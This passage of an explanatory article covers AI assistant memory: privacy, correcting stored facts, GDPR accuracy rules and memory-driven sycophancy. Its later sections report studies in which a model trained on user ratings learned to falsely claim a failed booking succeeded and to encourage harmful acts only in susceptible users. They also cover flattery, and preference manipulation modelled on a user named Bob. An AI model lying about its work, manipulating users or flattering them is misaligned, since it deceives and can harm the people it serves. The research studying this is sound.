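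If the ratings are right, about 185 notes, nearly three per person, had weak support or none. However, a note can accurately reflect a conversation and still be false by the time ChatGPT uses it, as with Ruth's working hours, which would have passed both tests.

The researchers also trained or prompted smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, then had them write a note for every message instead of about one in eleven. The share of notes containing sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. Dreaming draws on far more of a user's conversations than the old notes did, so it might also record a larger share of sensitive information, but the researchers didn't test this.

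Dash and colleagues propose a tool that would warn users about such notes before they send a message. It could reword "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a general question about ways to quit. They tried it on about 36 messages, and GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the reworded messages as revealing less about the user. Keeping facts out of the record protects users' privacy, but it also means the assistant can't use those facts later.

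### What survives a correction

Suppose Ruth's hospital hours have changed and she wants ChatGPT to stop relying on the old ones. She can say in a chat that they are out of date, or highlight them in her memory summary and type the new ones. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, describes the summary as only a high-level view. It may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, along with information from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A list of sources can appear below an answer, but it may not show everything that affected it. Ruth might therefore find nothing wrong in her summary and still get advice based on her old hours.

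Removing the hours completely takes more work. If she deletes the chat in which she mentioned them, any memory ChatGPT saved from it can remain. Deleting the saved memory doesn't delete the chat either. OpenAI tells users to delete both, then check the summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. OpenAI may also keep a log of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Two of the simpler controls leave the source of the information in place. "Don't mention this again" only reduces how often ChatGPT brings something up. If Ruth turns memory off, her old chats remain, so ChatGPT may learn the hours from them again when she turns it back on.

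Claude's new memory has a similar problem. When a user deletes a chat, the topics saved from it remain until she deletes them separately. The old version handled this better, removing the information from its summary within a day. If she deletes only the topic, the chat remains, and on paid plans Claude can search past chats if she asks.

Gemini users had the least precise controls over information from connected apps. In March 2026, Google told users that to delete something Gemini had remembered, they should delete every chat that mentioned it and disconnect the entire app it came from. Deleting a single email might take days to have any effect. In June, Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026) reported that Google was preparing a page where users could ask Gemini what information it had about them and correct that information.

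People had complained about such problems before these changes. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one participant described a model that kept changing his code to fit his first requirements, until he gave up and started again in a new environment. Another objected that the system showed him an updated memory but not which memory it had used. ChatGPT's list of sources partly addresses the second complaint.

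### An older ideal: scrutable user models

In the 1990s, Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued that user models should be scrutable, meaning that people can inspect a system's assumptions about them and the reasons for those assumptions. *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* (2018) traces how later researchers extended the idea to include changing the model.

*Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) gives the hypothetical example of Jane, who wonders why her personalised newspaper keeps showing her stories about Flipper films. Kay says Jane should be able to find the system's estimate of how much she likes these films and the evidence for it, such as her high ratings for similar films and her orders from an online shop. Kay's group built user models that made this possible by storing each piece of evidence with its source and drawing a conclusion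 only when a program needed one.

A record like this would help Ruth more than a bare note. If the entry for her working hours were labelled "from a conversation in February, when she worked at the hospital", she could see why it was wrong. She might also notice other entries with the same source, such as the name of her deputy. Current assistants provide only part of such a record. Claude's topics show what it has saved, and ChatGPT's list of sources shows some of the evidence behind an answer, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a full history for every conclusion.

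Part of the difficulty is technical. When a system stores its beliefs as rules or separate estimates, as Grundy and the programming tutor did, letting users see them is mostly a policy decision. A neural network may have no separate entry for a belief. None of the memory settings above would show the guesses a model makes in its activations, which is why the TalkTuner dashboard needed probes.

Another difficulty is that users rarely look at what a system records about them. *How to give the user a sense of control* describes a teaching program from Kay's university that adapted its lessons to students' goals and interests. Of the 113 students who registered for an early version, 29% explored how it adapted to them, and 27% of those, about nine students, checked what it had included for them.

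The designers then rebuilt the explanations and asked five people to try them. Each lesson had a link at the bottom labelled "How was this page adapted to you?", which opened a page with the added text in green and the omitted text in red. Only one person found the link without help, three needed help, and a browser fault opened the explanation automatically for the fifth. Most understood the explanation well enough to control what the program showed them. One person understood it but couldn't find the profile page to change her answers.

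This test was very small, and the program had only the information students entered on a short form. ChatGPT's summary draws on years of conversation, so checking it is more useful but harder to do thoroughly.

Memory errors can also feel more personal when the assistant acts as a companion. *Relic and Gumi* (2026) applies Kay's ideal to such assistants and points out that a hidden inference can feel like manipulation, and that even a correct memory can feel invasive if raised at the wrong moment. Its design also lets people inspect and correct other records, such as safety warnings and limits on the companion's behavior.

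### The legal right to accurate data

Kay supported her argument with a 1995 European directive that entitled people to see their data in intelligible form, along with any available information about its source. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the right of access, which Dash and colleagues' participants used. The GDPR also contains two rules about accuracy, both still in British law.

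Under the accuracy principle in Article 5, an organisation must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The right to rectification in Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of their own. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request.

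Ruth can ask for a correction only if she notices the mistake, and she may never notice it. The accuracy principle in Article 5 requires the company that runs the assistant to take reasonable steps to keep its data accurate even if nobody complains. It is much less clear what counts as reasonable when the only clue to the mistake is that she asked for help with a new-starter form.

These rules probably cover nearly everything in an assistant's memory, not just the 28% of notes that GPT-4o picked out. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. A note that someone likes Nirvana fits the definition if the company stores it in her account, even if it doesn't mention her name.

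Whether a record is accurate also depends on its purpose. In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled on the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who wanted to see his exam script. It held that his answers were his personal data, but that the right to rectification wouldn't let a candidate correct wrong answers after the exam. The script was meant to record what the candidate knew at the time, and wrong answers were an accurate record of that.

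By the same reasoning, an old chat in which Ruth says she works Monday to Thursday is probably still an accurate record of what she said, but a profile that presents those hours as current is inaccurate. She could insist that the company correct the profile, but she would have to use the right to erasure to have the chat removed. If the assistant can still search the chat, it may keep using the old hours even after the profile is corrected.

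### One state for the user and the model

*Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) proposes a design to prevent this. Patel's experiments in the previous section tried to train models to keep their own notes current, whereas Park and colleagues want the user to have the final say over which facts still hold, because she knows when something has changed, such as when a meeting has moved. Her corrections will work reliably only if the system computes its answers from the same record she edits.

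Transfiver keeps everything it retains from its interactions with a user in a single store, called the state. The state can change in two ways. The model updates it as it reads new messages, and the user can rewrite, retire or restore entries. The model's parameters hold general abilities but must not hold facts about a particular user.

To make the requirement exact, let H and H′ be two different histories of interaction, and let S(H) and S(H′) be the states they leave behind. Then

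if S(H) = S(H′), then P(behaviour | H, next input) = P(behaviour | H′, next input)

If two histories leave the same state, the system must behave the same way after both. Suppose Ruth erases every trace of the hospital, so that the state is the same as if she had never mentioned it. The assistant must then act as if she never had. If it still files messages according to her old hours, it must be getting those hours from somewhere outside the state.

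Developers can check for such leaks by saving the state, loading it into a fresh copy of the system and giving the original and the copy the same input. Any difference beyond ordinary randomness would point to a hidden source of information, such as a cached conversation. ChatGPT doesn't meet the requirement, because an old chat or file can still contain a mistake after the user corrects it in the summary.

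Park and colleagues tested part of the idea on 44 records from a public set of conversations in which a user gives a fact and later replaces it. For each question, a program chose four entries from the store and showed them to a language model. The researchers either left the outdated entry out of a single prompt or retired it in the store so that the program would stop choosing it. Both methods produced the same prompt for the first question, so accuracy was the same, at about two thirds. The two methods gave different results on the next turn. Where the three small models differed from one another, the table gives the range.

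| Result, out of 44 records | Left out of one prompt | Retired in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Old entry came back on the next turn | 31 | 0 |
| Model gave the current fact on the next turn | 19–23 | 29–31 |
| Model gave the earlier fact when asked for it | 0 | 14–17 |

The contrast between 31 and 0 follows almost directly from the set-up. Leaving an entry out of one prompt doesn't change the store, so the program could select it again. An ordinary database that marks entries as retired would do just as well. The drop in accuracy caused by the returning entries is more informative. Mistral, for example, went from 29 correct answers to 19.

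The test involved no users, and its records already identified which entry was out of date, so it doesn't show whether people would find and retire the right entries. It also didn't include the harder case that ChatGPT users face, in which someone permanently deletes one copy of a fact and another copy survives.

These 44 records also did not test the central requirement that the model has no other source of information about the user. Park and colleagues tested that in a much simpler model, which stored facts in a fixed format and did not handle free-form language. They say extending the design to free-form language and large memories remains an open problem.

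The simpler model also had trouble when a fact was removed without a replacement. The researchers gave it facts in two contexts, much as Ruth might have one set of working hours at the hospital and another at the university. Four of five trained versions kept the contexts apart, while the fifth largely merged them. When the researchers withdrew one context and asked about it again, those four versions all answered with facts from the other context instead of reporting that the information was missing.

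If Ruth told the assistant that her hospital hours no longer applied but hadn't yet given it her new ones, it should record her hours as "unknown", as in CUPMem. A system with this fault might instead use other hours it had on file, such as her deputy's.

Retiring an entry doesn't erase it, so a user who wants the company to stop storing it must also be able to delete it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a finished product would have to allow this.

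## Does knowing more about the user make a system behave better?

Suppose Ruth has corrected every entry in her assistant's memory. She then asks whether she was wrong to snap at a colleague who wanted to swap shifts. The memory includes the facts that she has just changed jobs and hates feeling taken for granted, so the assistant tells her she did nothing wrong. It might have told a stranger to apologise, which would have been better advice, even though everything in its memory about Ruth is true.

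### Do people prefer answers that use their information?

There is some evidence that user models help. Grundy, the librarian program, recommended books more successfully when it used a user model than when it chose at random. But choosing a novel depends almost entirely on taste, unlike most requests to an assistant.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compares answers to people's own questions. Participants had ChatGPT compile a profile of them and a list of their recent questions, and then added events from the past month. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with access to nine of the person's memories and one without any. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive. The researchers kept 821 judgements from 87 people.

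| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The results also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people tended to prefer the answers that Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%) and GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%) gave with memories, but they clearly preferred the answers that Gemini gave without them (60% to 31%).

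The study may understate the benefits of memory, because it left out questions that depended on an earlier conversation, such as "When am I next at work?", which an assistant without memory can't answer. The researchers also showed each person the 15 pairs of answers in which memories had made the biggest difference, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. People's preferences weren't very stable. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

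Language models were poor at predicting which answers people preferred. On 291 pairs of answers where the participant had a strong preference, a model that could see the person's memories picked the preferred answer only 60% of the time. It also chose the answers with memories much more often than people did. A company that relied on such a model to evaluate its memory feature could easily overestimate how much the feature helps.

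Even a reliable measure of preference wouldn't settle whether memory serves people well, since Ruth might prefer to hear that she did nothing wrong.

### Telling people what they want to hear

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it grows when a model has information about a real user. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 messages each.

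The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no other information, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from that history.

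| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

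A profile contains less information than the conversations it came from, yet in three models it had a much larger effect. One likely reason is that the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, while the conversation history came with no such instruction. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of information about the user from the effect of the instruction to use it. Giving the models the same instruction with somebody else's profile would have helped separate the two.

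Other results suggest that knowledge about the student wasn't the main cause of the increased sycophancy. Unrelated conversations, with no information about the student, raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. Jain and colleagues also measured, in two models, the effect of understanding the student's personality better, and found no significant difference.

(GPT-4o decided which answers were sycophantic, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The researchers had also removed many details from the Reddit posts, so the forum's verdicts may not always fit the shortened versions. That affects the percentages in the first column more than the changes.)

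The result was different for political explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations closer to her own views than when it couldn't infer her politics, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT. In this case, a more accurate user model did lead to more mirroring. That may serve a student badly if she wants to understand a policy, but it may be what she wants if she is drafting a campaign leaflet.

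*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory systems increased sycophancy more than chat history did, in tests of three such systems and five models. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from conversations. Perhaps a note such as "believes she was treated unfairly" records the user's opinion but omits the assistant's objections to it. As remedies, the paper proposes including the assistant's side of the conversation or summarising the history, which would fit this explanation.

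### Facts that turn up where they don't belong

Stored facts can also spoil answers to unrelated questions, a fault researchers call over-personalisation. If Ruth asks how a vaccine works, she probably doesn't want an explanation built around payroll.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 invented cases, each with a question and a list of memories about a user. The median failure rate across models was 53% in cases testing whether memories from one part of the user's life intruded on an unrelated answer, 97.8% in cases testing for sycophancy, and 16.5% in cases where the answer needed the memories.

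These failure rates are much higher than users should expect. A search program was used to find cases that made models fail, and a case counted as a failure if any of its three answers was bad. If each answer had an independent 22% chance of being bad, 53% of cases would fail. For sycophancy, the corresponding chance per answer is 72%, which is still very high. Swapping the memories between cases cut intrusions to between a half and a twelfth of their original rate, so the particular memories caused most of them.

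Models that were good at using relevant memories weren't reliably good at ignoring irrelevant ones.

| Model | Let an unrelated memory intrude | Gave a sycophantic answer | Failed to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |

GPT-4o seems restrained in the first column, but it also ignored many memories that it should have used.

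*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memory systems on 1,700 test items. Adding memory lowered their scores by 26% to 61%. Part of that drop was inevitable, because some items penalised any unnecessary mention of the user, and a model with no memories has nothing to mention. The items containing false statements are more informative. On a scale where 100 means the model fully resisted agreeing with the falsehood, GPT-4o mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

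The memory systems returned notes even when none of the stored notes were relevant. The models gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length, which may help explain the bad answers. The models tested are now old, and the strongest current ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant notes.

### When the user model changes the user

A user model can become accurate by changing the person it describes. Suppose Ruth's assistant wrongly guesses that she isn't interested in messages from her trade union and puts them at the bottom of her inbox. She stops seeing them, loses touch with what the union is doing, and after a year is no longer interested. Anyone who then checked the guess against her behaviour would wrongly conclude that it had been correct from the start.

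Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such situations mathematically. In the usual model of a system acting step by step, a person has one fixed set of rewards. Theirs lets the rewards change. The person has a "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. If s is the state of the world and a is the system's action, the next states have the probability

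P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

so the action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, which can also judge actions taken while the person is in a different state. She can therefore disapprove now of something she would enjoy after being persuaded.

The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it then stops, he returns to his original views. His rewards for each step are as follows.

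| | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Judged by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, leaving Bob alone scores 30 under his original preferences, and showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −300. Under his later preferences, leaving him alone scores −300 and showing him the theories scores 300. A system that serves his present preferences should leave him alone, and one that serves his later preferences should convert him.

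If each step is judged by the preferences Bob has at that moment, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which still beats the 30 points for leaving him alone. Over only two steps, showing him the theories would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20, so a system that plans less far ahead would leave him alone. But shorter planning isn't a general solution, because a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait when the loss of trust comes later.

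Someone could reply that converting Bob is the right choice if he truly ends up happier. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the two Bobs' points measure the same thing, so that a hundred points from one can cancel a hundred from the other. Philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense even within one person's life.

Always following someone's original preferences has problems too. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, even if he later had doubts. Or suppose Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that followed his original preference would push him into it and keep him there.

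The numbers in Bob's example also fit a different story. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energised, she does. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of what happens to Bob. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule that uses only the numbers can treat them differently.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious. The most cautious objective requires every version of the person to consider the system's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it also stops Diana's trainer from ever speaking.

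### Models trained on users' ratings

Bob's example shows that influencing a user can benefit a system, but not that real training would teach a system to do it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with a small model, Llama 3 8B. They repeatedly trained it to give answers more like those simulated users had rated highly and less like those the users had rated badly.

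In one setting, the model tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly when it encouraged them, so it learned to do that.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward sensible advice. Only 2% still rewarded encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to tell the groups apart, encouraging harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and giving the others appropriate advice. This personalisation relied on an accurate estimate of the user and earned the highest possible ratings. The model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change after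 training, because those tests contained few of the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

The experiment shows that a system can learn through training to identify users who reward harmful answers, even if they are rare. The researchers had decided in advance which users would reward these answers, so the results don't measure how common such people are.

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. The company said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT flattered users in general, whereas the model in the experiment singled out particular users. The later studies of memory tested finished models, so they can't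 show how much of the sycophancy they found came from training on ratings.

### Storing less, using less and flattering less

An assistant can't misuse a fact it never stored. Pulipaka and colleagues recommend not storing inappropriate memories, and Claude already leaves out sensitive subjects by default. But the researchers didn't test a rule for what to store. The nearest evidence is that turning memories off substantially reduced sycophancy, but doing so also removes every benefit of memory. A good rule would be hard to write because seemingly harmless facts can cause problems too. In their tests, the worst intrusions came from memories about education appearing in answers about health.

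There is more evidence about using memories only when they are relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. The strictest setting cut intrusions from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models failed 97% of the questions that needed a memory, up from 20%. When a language model chose the memories instead, intrusions fell only to 31%, failures to use a needed memory rose from 19% to 27%, and sycophancy hardly changed. A relevance filter will let through a note saying that Ruth thinks she was treated unfairly, because the note is relevant to her question about the colleague.

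Improved instructions gave a better trade-off. The best prompt, which a program had refined using the models' errors, instructed them to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's opinions as facts. Hu and colleagues found that filtering or condensing memories after retrieval raised scores by up to 20%, but the methods with the largest gains often made models worse at recalling facts about the user.

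In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), Feng, Gan and colleagues had the model reason about what the user probably meant before deciding which memories to use. This fixed 80% of the bad answers they had collected from a large commercial assistant. Because those answers were all bad, the figure doesn't show how often the method would make a good one worse.

The evidence for training against flattery is weaker. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training of their therapy chatbot, but it kept most of its harmful behaviour even when these examples made up to three quarters of the data. The examples did improve its scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the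 error and started talking users out of their trips instead.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a program that predicted people's strong preferences between answers with and without memories 73% of the time, and that could be used as a training signal. Nobody has yet reported training an assistant with it, and a signal based on what people prefer could reward flattery again. The most encouraging result is that students' histories and profiles didn't make GPT 5.1 significantly more sycophantic. This suggests that a model can use memory without becoming more sycophantic, but the study can't show which part of GPT 5.1's training made the difference.
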